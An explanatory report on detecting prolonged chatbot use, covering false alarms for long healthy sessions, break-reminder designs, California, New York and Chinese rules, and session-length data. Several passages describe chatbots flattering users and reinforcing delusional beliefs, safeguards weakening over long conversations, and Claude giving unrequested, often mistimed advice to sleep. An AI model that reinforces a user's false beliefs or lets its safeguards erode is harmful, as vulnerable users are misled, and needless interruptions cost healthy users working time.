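# Long but healthy chatbot sessions as false alarms in detecting prolonged use

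## What a prolonged-use detector measures, and what counts as a false alarm

A prolonged-use detector is any rule or model that flags a person as having used a chatbot for too long. It may use elapsed time, the number of messages, or the text of the conversation. Chatbot makers and lawmakers want such detectors because some people who came to harm while using chatbots had very long conversations with them. But many people who spend hours with a chatbot may be doing something ordinary, such as writing code or studying for an exam, and a detector based on length will flag them too.

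A programmer spends five hours with a chatbot on a single bug, pasting in error messages, trying the suggested fixes and reporting what broke next. Another user spends five hours in a delusional spiral, a run of exchanges in which user and chatbot reinforce a false belief. He thinks he has found a hidden pattern in prime numbers, the chatbot agrees that it is remarkable, and each reply leads to a bigger claim. Because the sessions are equally long, an alarm set at three hours goes off for both, and no other time limit would flag the second user without also flagging the programmer.

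### Units of length

A threshold for "too long" must specify a unit of use. A turn is one user message and the reply to it. A conversation is one chat thread, which the user may return to over several days. A session is one continuous stretch of use and may span several conversations. A user-week is all of one person's use of the chatbot in a week.

The same person's use can be long by one of these units and short by another. The three users below are invented, and so are the three alarms, which go off at three hours in a session, 200 turns in a conversation, and ten hours in a week.

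| User | Longest session | Longest conversation | Use in the week | Alarm that goes off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer, one Saturday, three threads | 5 hours | 40 turns | 5 hours | Session |
| Novelist, one thread, 20 minutes a day for a month | 20 minutes | 240 turns | 2 h 20 min | Conversation |
| Person who opens a fresh chat four times a day, 40 minutes each | 40 minutes | 15 turns | 18 h 40 min | Week |

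Each alarm flags only one of the three users. Session length also depends on a choice about how much idle time ends a session. If the programmer goes to lunch for 45 minutes, her work counts as two medium sessions under a rule that closes a session after 30 idle minutes, but as one long session under a rule that waits an hour.

The choice of unit also changes published figures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, but only 0.03% of messages do.

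### Signals, and what a model has without a clock

A detector can use five kinds of signal, all of which the company that runs the chatbot can log on its servers. The language model that writes the replies receives only the text that the company's software passes to it, as tokens (words or pieces of words).

- Elapsed time. The model lacks this unless the software writes timestamps into the text.
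- Turn count. The model can in principle count the turns in front of it, but a new conversation starts the count again.
- Tokens, meaning the sheer amount of text. The model has this, with the same limit.
- Time of day. The model lacks this too, unless the user mentions it or the software supplies it.
- The content of the text. The model has this, and it is the only one of the five that could separate the programmer from the man with the prime numbers.

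Garikaparthi (2026) writes in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that a model "observes tokens, not elapsed time". When he asked models how long they had just spent on a task, GPT-4o answered "30 seconds" for jobs that had run ten minutes. His experiments cover the model's own working time, not the user's, but the model lacks the same kind of information in both cases. *Before You Continue* (2026), which tested 13 models on time-dependent advice, reports that most common chatbots do not add timestamps to messages. In spring 2026, Anthropic's *System Prompts* said that the company's apps gave its chatbot Claude information "such as the current date" at the start of every conversation. The later edition, *System prompts*, no longer mentions the date, but it says that Anthropic publishes only one of several versions of each current prompt. A date at the start would not help much, because the model still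 could not tell a five-minute exchange from a five-hour one.

Models can roughly estimate elapsed time from the amount of text. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, asked six models which of two chatbot replies had taken longer to generate. With no timing information, the models chose correctly in 67% to 92% of cases, mostly by picking the longer text. This works for the chatbot's half of an exchange because a model generates text at a fairly steady speed. It doesn't work for the user's half because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a person may think for a long time and type one line, or paste in a long passage in a second. Most of a five-hour session is the user's time (reading, typing, testing, being away from the desk), so token counts are least reliable for the part a session detector would need to measure.

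The number of turns is the other substitute for elapsed time. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had two copies of GPT-5.1 negotiate a job offer against a deadline. The copies closed 98% to 100% of deals when the limit was a number of turns. When the limit was in seconds, they closed 4% if it was announced only once, at the start, and 32% if every message included the remaining time. Sehgal and colleagues caution that this rise does not necessarily mean the models had simply lost track of time, because the updates may also have made the deadline more salient.

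*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that models use the number of turns as a stand-in for time. The researchers tested 18 models on whether to look a fact up again or rely on an earlier answer that might be out of date. The models looked things up more often as the number of turns grew, with or without timestamps, even when the researchers compared only conversations with roughly the same elapsed time. They conclude that models may use turns as a rule of thumb for staleness. The study didn't ask models whether a person should take a break, so applying this result to prolonged use is an inference. If it holds, a chatbot that suggests breaks on its own initiative responds more to the number of turns than to elapsed time. It would suggest a break sooner to a programmer who sends 150 short messages in two hours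 than to a person who writes twelve long ones in five.

Errors about the time of day are easier to notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, collected complaints from Reddit users whom Claude had told to get some rest. One user said this often happened at around 8:30 in the morning. An Anthropic employee called the habit "a bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix. These are anecdotes and nobody has established the cause, but a model without a clock would be expected to make such mistakes.

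A model that has a clock may not check it. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) gave five models a clock they could check when a user came back to an old conversation. They checked it in 158 of 210 replies when the user's message left out the date, and in 30 of 210 when the message included the date. One of the five models almost never checked the clock.

Getting a model to act on the time is harder. The scenarios in *Before You Continue* each contain a rule that depends on time and a later request that may break it. In one, a patient due for sedation at 11:30 may drink clear fluids until two hours before, and at 10:05 asks whether to sip or gulp a bottle of water. Kimi K3 recommended steady sips, although the cutoff had passed at 9:30. The 13 models answered direct questions about elapsed time correctly 92.4% of the time but caught only 30.5% of the broken rules. On a smaller set of 33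 scenarios, they still missed 37.4% of violations when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) stated how much time had passed. So a company that wants an alarm based on hours would do better to run it on its own servers than to rely on the model to act on the time.

### The four outcomes

A detector can be right or wrong about both harmful and healthy sessions. Suppose it screens 1,000 sessions, 10 of them harmful, and flags 8 of the harmful ones and 99 of the 990 healthy ones. It has then missed 2 harmful sessions and raised 99 false alarms.

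- The 8 harmful sessions it flags are true positives.
- The 99 healthy sessions it flags are false positives, or false alarms.
- The 2 harmful sessions it passes over are false negatives, or misses.
- The 891 healthy sessions it leaves alone are true negatives.

Four ratios describe how well the detector works. The base rate is the share of all sessions that are harmful, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful sessions that the detector flags, 8 in 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, 8 in 107, or about 7.5%. The likelihood ratio is the share of harmful sessions flagged divided by the share of healthy sessions flagged, 80% divided by 10%, or 8.

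The likelihood ratio ties the others together, through a form of Bayes' rule:

odds of harm after a flag = odds of harm before × likelihood ratio

Before the flag, the odds of harm were 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. The flag multiplies these odds by 8, giving 8 to 99, which is the same 8 in 107. A flag from this detector is therefore real evidence of harm, but more than nine in ten of the people it flags are fine.

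The counts in *Before You Continue* allow the same arithmetic on real output, though the target there is a broken timing rule and has nothing to do with prolonged use. The 13 models together flagged 3,474 of 11,401 requests that broke a rule and 342 of 17,511 that did not. Recall is 30.5%, the false-alarm rate is just under 2%, and the likelihood ratio comes to about 16. Precision is 91%, which sounds excellent, but 39% of the requests in this comparison broke a rule. With the same hit and false-alarm rates and a base rate of 1%, precision would fall to about 14%. (The test may be harsh on the models here, because most of the permitted requests sat deliberately close to the limit.)

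Recall and false alarms also tend to rise together. Claude Opus 5 caught 84.9% of the broken rules and warned needlessly on 7.0% of the permitted requests, while GPT-5.5 caught 36.6% and warned needlessly on 1.0%. The likelihood ratios are about 12 and 38, so a warning from GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence of a violation, but GPT-5.5 misses nearly two violations in three. OpenAI describes the same trade-off in its monitoring of sensitive conversations and compares it to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

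### Length as the target, harm as the target

All of these calculations depend on a definition of what the detector is supposed to find. For prolonged use there are two possible targets, and people easily confuse them. If the target is length itself, the detector should find everyone who has been on for more than three hours. If the target is harm, length is only a clue to it. The same alarms for the same people will be scored differently depending on which target the designers meant.

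| Case | Three-hour alarm | If the target is length | If the target is harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer, five hours on a bug | Goes off | True positive | False positive |
| Person five hours into a delusional spiral | Goes off | True positive | True positive |
| Delusional spiral in 20-minute sessions every night | Silent | True negative | False negative |
| Ten minutes on a recipe | Silent | True negative | True negative |

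If the target is length, a clock on the company's servers makes almost no errors, and flagging a healthy five-hour session is a correct detection. The programmer may find the alarm annoying, but the detector worked as designed, so her objection is to the rule. Length is a coherent target, and it is the one a parent has in mind when they want a child off the screen after an hour.

The programmer counts as a false alarm only if the detector is meant to find harm. Her session is then a benign long session, one that passes the threshold without harming the user. The claim that benign long sessions are the main source of false alarms makes sense only if the target is harm. The same is true of the opposite concern in the third row, that a time-based detector misses people whose trouble occurs in short sessions.

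OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance is an example of a target that does not mention length. It separates healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as signs that a user has become exclusively attached to the chatbot "at the expense of real-world relationships, their well-being, or obligations". Someone who talks to a chatbot for fifteen minutes a day and has stopped answering friends could meet this definition, while the programmer, on the facts given, does not. Length can still count as evidence, because five hours with a chatbot sometimes take time away from sleep or a job. But whoever applies the definition has to look at what the person is giving up, which the length of a session does not show.

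Harm is much harder to score than length. Two people with the same log will agree on whether a session passed three hours, but they may well disagree on whether it was doing damage. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether a model's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging the replies, and the users' state is probably even harder to judge from a transcript. This kind of disagreement affects any measured false-alarm rate, because a session that one reviewer marks as a false alarm may be a correct detection to another.

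## How chatbots now decide that a session has gone on too long

Most break reminders now in chatbots appear after a set time, regardless of what the user is doing. A company, a legislature or the user chooses the interval. These reminders don't depend on signs of harm, which are hard to identify from a transcript. Claude departs from this pattern in two ways. Anthropic has added extra instructions to the model's input once a conversation grows long, and Claude has also told people to go to bed, though no one knows quite why.

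### Clocks in the interface

ChatGPT has had a break reminder since 4 August 2025, when OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* announced "gentle reminders during long sessions". The sample pop-up reads "Just checking in", followed by "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" It has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and users are free to carry on.

OpenAI did not say when a session counts as long. It promised to keep tuning when and how the reminders appear, so both the threshold and the wording may have changed since. Without the threshold, nobody outside the company can work out how often the pop-up reaches healthy users. Counting button clicks wouldn't show this either, because the programmer with her bug and the man with his prime numbers both have a reason to press "Keep chatting".

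The company has also given two accounts of what the reminder is for. The first announcement presented it as a way to keep users in control of their time, and discussed people who show signs of delusion or dependency in a separate paragraph. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) listed it among the safeguards for conversations that suggest someone is vulnerable, and changed "long sessions" to "very long sessions". Showing the reminder to the programmer is therefore correct under the first account, which targets length, but a false alarm under the second, which targets harm.

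The later post also gives a reason to worry about length that is unrelated to the user's state of mind. OpenAI says its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against the safeguards. If that is right, long conversations carry some extra risk for anyone who might need those safeguards.

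A session timer does little to prevent this problem, though, because it comes from the messages that have built up in one conversation. The novelist with the month-long thread never has a long session, but her conversation may be well past the length at which OpenAI starts to worry. A break would not help her much if she returned to the same thread, since the model would still be working from the same long text. Starting a new conversation would probably help more.

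Microsoft's Copilot has shown a similar pop-up, and the best account of it describes a benign long session. In February 2026, a writer for Windows Latest, a news site about Microsoft products, was using the web version of Copilot for light research over several hours. A message appeared at the top of the chat, with a button to dismiss it: "Time for a break? Copilot is an AI, but you're not." The writer at first thought it meant a usage limit was near, but no limit came.

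The Copilot tab had been open for hours, but the writer sent a prompt only every 10 or 15 minutes and used other tabs in between. At that pace, the writer would send 16 to 24 prompts in four hours. If each exchange took two minutes to type and read, the writer spent only 32 to 48 minutes of that time using Copilot. Such an alarm may count the time a tab stays open, treat prompts 15 minutes apart as part of one session, or add up use across the day. The writer could only guess at the rule and had not seen anyone else report the message, so this case can't show how Copilot treats long sessions in general.

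This was a false alarm by the harm definition, but the writer enjoyed it and reported that it felt nice to take a breather. People may not mind a reminder they don't need, which matters when judging how bad false alarms are.

The evidence for Google's Gemini is thinner. Ferra.ru's *ИИ Google Gemini в Android начнёт советовать «отлипнуть» от него* (January 2026), a second-hand report on a Russian technology site, described traces of a break reminder in a beta version of the Google app for Android, which includes Gemini. The message suggests a short break after long use and adds that Gemini is not human, even if its answers sound natural. The report gives no interval, and its suggestion that users might be able to set their own, as they can on YouTube, is speculation. The traces show that Google was working on the feature, but companies sometimes drop such features before release.

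The Copilot and Gemini messages both combine a suggestion to rest with a statement that the chatbot is an AI. California law requires this combination for some users, although neither report links the messages to the law.

### Clocks set by law

California, New York and China require some chatbots to interrupt long use. California's rule is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). New York's is in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), a one-sentence section of the state's General Business Law, and the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) sets out which products it covers. In China, five government agencies issued interim measures on human-like AI services in April 2026, which took effect on 15 July, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms. This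 account of the Chinese rules follows City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's full Japanese translation.

| | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | At least every three hours | At the start (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours | Every two hours of continuous use |
| Who receives the notice | Users the operator knows to be minors | All users | All users |
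| Required message | Take a break; the chatbot is not human | The user is not communicating with a human | Pay attention to how long you have been using the service |
| Exemption for working tools | Bots used only for purposes such as productivity, internal research or technical assistance | Systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance | Work assistants, education and research services without continuing emotional interaction |

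Only California requires advice to take a break. The state lawmaker Alex Bores explained the purpose of New York's notice in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He said that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it like a human, and that an interruption can disrupt the process by which some of them develop feelings for it. On that reasoning, the notice at three hours is meant to correct a false impression, regardless of how tired the user is, and a programmer who has never thought of her chatbot as a friend doesn't have that impression.

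China's draft rule of December 2025 would have required providers to ask users to take a break after two hours (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The final rule only requires providers to remind users to watch the time, either in the dialogue itself or through a pop-up.

Sources differ on who must get that reminder. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), an English summary by another law firm, lists it as a duty toward users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction. In City-Yuwa's translation, Article 18 requires a prominent notice that the content comes from an AI when the provider finds a tendency to dependence, and a separate sentence requires a usage reminder every two hours without that condition. The difference matters a great deal for false alarms, because the reminder goes to everyone under City-Yuwa's translation but only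 to people whom some other detector has already flagged under the summary. The translation is probably the better guide, since it follows the article sentence by sentence, while the summary compresses it into a table.

City-Yuwa reads Article 18 as containing two alarms, one for harm and one for session length. The measures specify the session length to the hour, but they do not define what a tendency to dependence looks like or how providers should detect it, so providers have to work out both.

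Under all three rules, the timing of notices on a covered service does not depend on the session's content. If the programmer worked for five hours on such a service, she would get two notices in China, at two hours and at four, and two in New York, at the start and at three hours. In California she would get one notice only if the operator knew she was a minor, and otherwise none. Operators in the two American states may send notices more often than this. None of the three rules defines how long a pause must be to end a session, so the effect of her 45-minute lunch depends on how the operator interprets words such as "continuing".

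Whether a law covers a service depends on its exemptions, and differences in their wording affect healthy users. California defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, which are giving human-like responses, meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship across many interactions. The state exempts a bot "used only for" work purposes. A general assistant such as ChatGPT would have difficulty qualifying, since OpenAI reports that people use it for life advice, coaching and support as well as coding. So a 16-year-old who spends an afternoon on programming homework could well receive the notice if the operator knows her age, though a court might read the definition more narrowly.

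New York's rule has a different scope. It covers AI companions that remember earlier interactions, ask emotional questions unprompted, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, so an assistant sold as a work tool may be exempt even if some customers talk to it about their private lives. The exemption spares the programmer an unnecessary notice, but the man with the prime numbers may also get no notice if his delusional spiral takes place on the same assistant.

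China's exemption covers work assistants, question-answering, education and scientific research, but only where the service does not involve continuing emotional interaction. A nominal work tool that also offers companionship is therefore still subject to the rule. Like the American exemptions, China's applies to whole services rather than individual sessions. A novelist drafting dialogue on a companion app would get the reminder every two hours, and the text has no provision that lets the provider turn it off for users who are working.

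The penalties also push operators towards more reminders. In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Chinese authorities can fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to correct a breach or the circumstances are serious, and up to 200,000 yuan if the breach has harmed someone's life or health. There is no comparable penalty for an unnecessary reminder, so an operator has good reason to send one when it is unsure whether a session counts as continuous or whether its product counts as a companion.

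The California law won't produce data on how well those notices work. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they have for suicidal ideation, but they don't have to report how many break notices they sent, who received them, or whether anyone stopped. China's rules come a little closer to producing such data, because providers that have to carry out a safety assessment must include the time people spend on the service. That figure only measures usage, though, and the assessment goes to the authorities, with no requirement to publish it.

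### An instruction added to the model's input

Anthropic's long-conversation reminder is a block of instructions added to the text Claude receives once a conversation is long enough. The user isn't told to stop, but Claude's replies may change. Fitzgerald, a user, quotes parts of the reminder in his opinion piece *The Long Conversation Problem*. He saw them in the reasoning Claude displays before it answers.

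According to the passages he quotes, Claude should not begin a reply by praising the user's question or idea. It should evaluate theories critically, point out errors or a lack of evidence in dubious ones, and give honest feedback even when the user may not want to hear it. If it notices signs of "mania, psychosis, dissociation, or loss of attachment with reality", it should avoid reinforcing the user's beliefs.

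Length alone triggers the instructions, and the content of the conversation then affects what Claude does with them. They are meant to have a large effect for the man with the prime numbers, because the chatbot that has been calling his pattern remarkable should start looking for the flaw in it. The programmer gets fewer compliments, and a more critical look at her proposed fixes might even help her. The mental health instruction should not affect her, because it applies only if Claude notices signs of a problem. If the model applies the instructions sensibly, a false alarm of this kind could do less harm than a pop-up.

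Fitzgerald complains that the reminder takes no account of the subject, the user's expertise or how well the work is going. He describes Claude turning from a collaborator into a critic mid-conversation, and says the reminder appeared several times while he was writing his article with Claude. He also quotes a user who says that every recent conversation that ran long enough had become a discussion of how annoying the reminders were, "essentially making Claude unusable for extended conversation". If this happens often, healthy users are losing working time to a safeguard meant for others.

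Fitzgerald doesn't count how often this happens, the users are anonymous, and he asserts psychological harm without measuring it. Some of his summary also goes beyond the text he quotes. For example, he says that Claude is instructed to treat extended engagement as inherently suspicious, but none of the quoted passages contains that instruction. His complaint that length alone triggers the reminder is more persuasive, because it fits what happened during his own writing.

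His main remedy is to hide the instructions from users, or to build the behaviour into training. Hiding them would spare people from reading that Claude should watch them for signs of psychosis. But it would not change the number of false alarms, and healthy users whose chatbot had become less warm would no longer know why.

Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its consumer apps, including past versions, but not those for Claude Code, its programming tool, or Claude Cowork, which handles longer-running tasks with files and email. Outsiders therefore can't check the instructions for two products in which long working sessions seem especially likely. Anthropic also updates its system prompts periodically, and the reminder's wording may have changed since Fitzgerald copied it.

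### Claude's advice to go to sleep

The bedtime remarks are part of Claude's own replies, and no timer is known to trigger them. In a May 2026 article, Quiroz-Gutierrez found that hundreds of people on Reddit had reported them, in posts going back months. Some users were simply told to "get some rest", while another was told "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight". A few users found the messages thoughtful, but others were annoyed, partly because Claude often had the time wrong.

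We can't calculate a rate from hundreds of reports, because nobody has counted the conversations in which Claude made no such remark. The reports probably also overstate how often the remarks are mistaken, since users are more likely to post about being told to go to bed in the morning than at 2 a.m. And they don't show how many of these users were exhausted, so we can't tell how many of the remarks were false alarms.

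Users suspected a deliberate wellbeing feature or a scheme to save computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez considers both unlikely, partly because Claude does not receive information about a person's usage. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, suggested that the model may be repeating a phrase that appears in similar situations in its training data. Leo Derikiants, who runs an independent AI lab, suggested that the cause could be an instruction in the system prompt. He also suggested that the model may start to produce closing phrases such as "good night" as its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, fills up.

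These explanations predict different false alarms. If the remarks come from patterns in the training data, cues such as a mention of tiredness or the natural end of a task should trigger them, and this could happen even in a short conversation. If the filling context window is the cause, the amount of text should matter most, and the chatbot would suggest sleep earlier in the session to a programmer who pastes in long error logs than to someone who types short messages all night. Running the same conversation at several lengths would help distinguish the two explanations.

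Newer models have appeared since Sam McAllister, the Anthropic employee who spoke of a "character tic", hoped for a fix. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2 launched on 9 November 2026 with a context window of a million tokens. If Derikiants's second explanation is right, only a very long conversation would trigger the remark on a model like that. But the launch doesn't show that the tic has been fixed, and the complaints from the spring are evidence only about older models.

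What a user writes can give a chatbot better grounds for recommending sleep than the length of the session. In August 2025, OpenAI described an update it was preparing for GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT. In its example, a user who has not slept for two nights says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. The updated model would explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend that he rest before doing anything else. It could respond this way in the first minute of a session, and the programmer in her fifth hour would not get the same advice unless she wrote something similar.

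### Limits that users set for themselves

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced Reflect, a dashboard that summarises what a person has been using Claude for and when. *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) also announced two optional controls, break reminders and quiet hours. According to Anthropic's help page, *Set break reminders and quiet hours*, users choose how much time they can spend with Claude in a day before a reminder appears, and can then stop using Claude, or snooze or dismiss the reminder. For quiet hours, they pick days and times. If they open Claude during those hours, they see a reminder that they had set the time aside, which they can bypass by pressing "Continue".

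The break reminder adds up the whole day's use, so it can detect long use split across several chats, which a session timer misses. Someone who opens four 40-minute chats a day would reach a two-hour daily limit at the end of the third. Engadget's *How to use Claude's Reflect dashboard* lists limits of 15, 30 or 45 minutes, up to a few hours.

Ryn Linthicum, Anthropic's head of wellbeing policy, told Engadget that the company had no internal system for measuring time spent on Claude when it began work on the dashboard. Shortly after launch, the tab for time spent was still marked "coming soon". The lack of such a system limited what Anthropic could know about how long healthy sessions last, and makes it less likely that the bedtime remarks in the spring came from a hidden usage timer.

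A reminder during a healthy session isn't a false alarm if the user chose the limit. If the programmer asks for a reminder after three hours, she should get one even when her work is going well, and she can raise the limit if the reminder annoys her. The greater weakness of this design is probably that it will miss unhealthy sessions. The man with the prime numbers believes he is close to a major discovery, so he has little reason to set a limit or heed a reminder.

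Quiet hours have another advantage over Claude's own remarks because they use an actual clock. A nurse who works nights can set hers for the daytime, or not set any, so that she isn't told to go to bed at the start of her shift.

Neither control depends on what the user is doing, even though the dashboard beside them summarises the types of task a person works on. For a break reminder, the user sets only an amount of time. eWeek's *Anthropic Reflect Links Claude Memory to a New AI Usage Recap* reports that the dashboard's recap leaves out activity in Claude Code and Claude Cowork. The reminders operate independently of the recap, so this exclusion doesn't show whether an afternoon in Claude Code counts towards the daily limit. Whether many programmers ever see the reminder will depend on whether that time counts.

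### The triggers compared

None of the companies here has described a threshold that changes with the user's task. The laws consider purpose, but only for each product as a whole.

| Trigger | Signal | Who sets the threshold | Does task type matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT pop-up | Session length, exact measure undisclosed | OpenAI | None announced |
| Copilot pop-up | Apparently hours of use, exact measure unknown | Microsoft | Apparently not; it appeared during research |
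| Gemini reminder (seen in a beta) | Long use, interval unknown | Google, perhaps the user | Unknown |
| California notice | Three hours of continuing interaction, known minors only | Legislature | By product: exempts bots used only for work and technical purposes |
| New York notice | Start of use, then three hours of continuing interaction | Legislature | By product: exempts tools designed and marketed mainly for work |
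| China's usage reminder | Two hours of continuous use | Government agencies | By service: exempts work, study and research tools without continuing emotional interaction |
| China's dependence notice | Signs of dependence or addiction | Provider, since the measures give no test | Same exemption |
| Long-conversation reminder | Length of the conversation, cutoff undisclosed | Anthropic | Not for the trigger; content affects what Claude does next |
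| Claude's advice to sleep | Unknown | Nobody, as far as is known | Unknown |
| Claude break reminder | Total time in a day | User | No |
| Claude quiet hours | Day and time of day | User | No |

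## How long healthy sessions run in coding, writing, research, tutoring and fiction

Most chatbot conversations end after one or two exchanges, so an alarm set at 200 turns flags only a small minority. How many of those flags are false depends on what people are using the long conversations for. The best data are on coding, where Anthropic has timed its own agent. Some message counts exist for writing and fiction, but there is very little data on research and tutoring. The log collections don't record whether users were well, so their figures describe ordinary use and can only approximate healthy use.

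### The overall distribution

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares conversation lengths in several public chatbot datasets. The median is one turn, meaning one user message and one reply, in both WildChat, which has about 3.2 million ChatGPT conversations, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has a million conversations from a site where people try out different models. The median is two turns in ShareChat's own dataset of 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude chose to make public.

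Other papers report different medians for the same collections because they count differently. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, report a median of two for WildChat, but they appear to count each message as a turn, which would make two turns one question and one answer. By their count, such single exchanges make up over 60% of WildChat. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, also report a median of two for WildChat, and three for the ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok conversations in ShareChat. They count an answer and the user's next message as one pair, so a conversation with two pairs contains three user messages. This method excludes anyone who asked one question and left, so their medians are too high for conversations in general.

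Mean conversation lengths are well above the medians because a few conversations are very long. ShareChat's mean is 4.62 turns, more than twice its median. In the Gemini conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed, the median is 3 pairs and the mean is 11.2.

*Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) gives a better view of this tail. It examined an older set of 87,957 conversations from ShareGPT, a site for sharing ChatGPT logs. About 65% ended within ten messages, or five exchanges, but some ran past 700 messages. The study suggests that those users never opened a new chat when they changed topics. If so, some of the longest recorded conversations may come from people who keep everything in one thread, like the novelist who made 20-minute visits over a month.

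The study then removed 8,412 conversations, nearly 10% of the total, as outliers in length. The rule discards conversations far below the lower quartile or far above the upper one. More than a quarter of the conversations had only two messages, so none could fall far below the lower quartile, and all those removed must have been long. The remaining distribution therefore leaves out the conversations that a prolonged-use detector would be most likely to flag.

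### What the public collections leave out

These collections give conversation length in messages but are much less useful for estimating session length in hours. Three gaps matter for false alarms.

The way ShareChat and WildChat were collected could make private, emotional conversations look rarer than they are. Yan and colleagues found ShareChat's share links through the Internet Archive, so every conversation in it is one that somebody chose to show to others. People probably share a clever answer more readily than a long conversation in which they confided in a chatbot. WildChat's users received free access in exchange for letting researchers keep their logs, and Yan and colleagues argue that people who know they are being watched may behave differently.

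ShareChat also doesn't link conversations by the same person, and it has user counts only for Perplexity. If a student opened eight ChatGPT threads in one evening and shared them all, they would look like eight short conversations by eight people. An alarm based on sessions or user-weeks would treat them as one person's use, so ShareChat can't show how often such an alarm would go off.

Session duration is also hard to measure. ShareChat preserves a timestamp for each turn only for ChatGPT and Grok conversations. ThoughtTrace records times, and its median conversation has eight messages, but the researchers paid participants to complete tasks in ten-minute windows. Because this design caps conversation length, the data can't show how long people continue without a time limit.

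### Coding

Programming sessions run long because the user has to try out each answer and, when something else breaks, come back with the new error message. In a chat window, people copy and test the code by hand. A coding agent such as Claude Code does much of this for them. After one instruction, it reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes or needs a decision.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The typical session had about four turns, not much more than an ordinary chat. But on average, each prompt set off around ten actions and the agent wrote 2,400 words per turn, so four turns come to nearly 10,000 words. An alarm based on the amount of text might flag such a session almost at once, while an alarm set at 200 turns would not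 flag it.

An alarm based on the amount of text would also give more false alarms for skilled users. In sessions that Anthropic's classifier rated as expert, a typical prompt produced about 3,200 words of output, compared with roughly 600 in novice sessions. The experts gave more precise instructions, and the agent did more work per prompt.

According to the same report, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. A footnote explains that Anthropic counted the hours in which Claude Code was actively running, rather than the time people spent typing to it. It is unclear from the wording whether an hour counts in full if the agent ran for only part of it. A small number of very heavy users can also pull up the average. The figure presumably comes from separate usage records, because the 400,000 sessions work out at fewer than two per person.

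Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the decline came from a rapidly growing user base and from people returning to more tightly defined work after the holidays.

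Four turns of 45 seconds make three minutes of agent time, so it would take 400 such sessions to fill the weekly average of 20 hours. Multiplying typical values is crude, but rounding can't explain a gap this large. Most of the weekly average must come from heavy users and unusually long turns, or from a generous way of counting hours. Either way, 20 hours is a poor estimate of an ordinary user's weekly use.

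#### Agent time and human time

None of these figures gives the time a person was engaged, which is what a detector of prolonged use is supposed to measure. Human time can be longer than agent time, because the user reads the code, tests it and thinks about what to ask next. It can also be much shorter, as when the programmer gives her agent a large task before her 45-minute lunch. In an ordinary chat, the break might have ended her session. Here the agent works the whole time, so the log may show no idle period, and her lunch would then count as part of the session.

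How closely people watch the agent depends partly on experience. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, which keeps the user nearby. Anthropic found that newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, so some of them were following the work even though they had stopped approving every step. One person might watch closely throughout a 45-minute turn, while another might be away from the computer.

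Data from Jellyfish, a vendor that links records of coding-agent use to its customers' code repositories, suggest that people are less involved during the longest runs. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports a median of 1 minute for Claude Code, 8 minutes at the 95th percentile, 27 at the 99th and 94 at the 99.9th. The article calls these session durations, but its appendix defines the measure, "wall minutes", per turn, so the figures probably describe single runs of the agent. The formula also adds one minute to every run, so the lowest possible value is 1 and a median of 1 only means that at least half the runs were very short.

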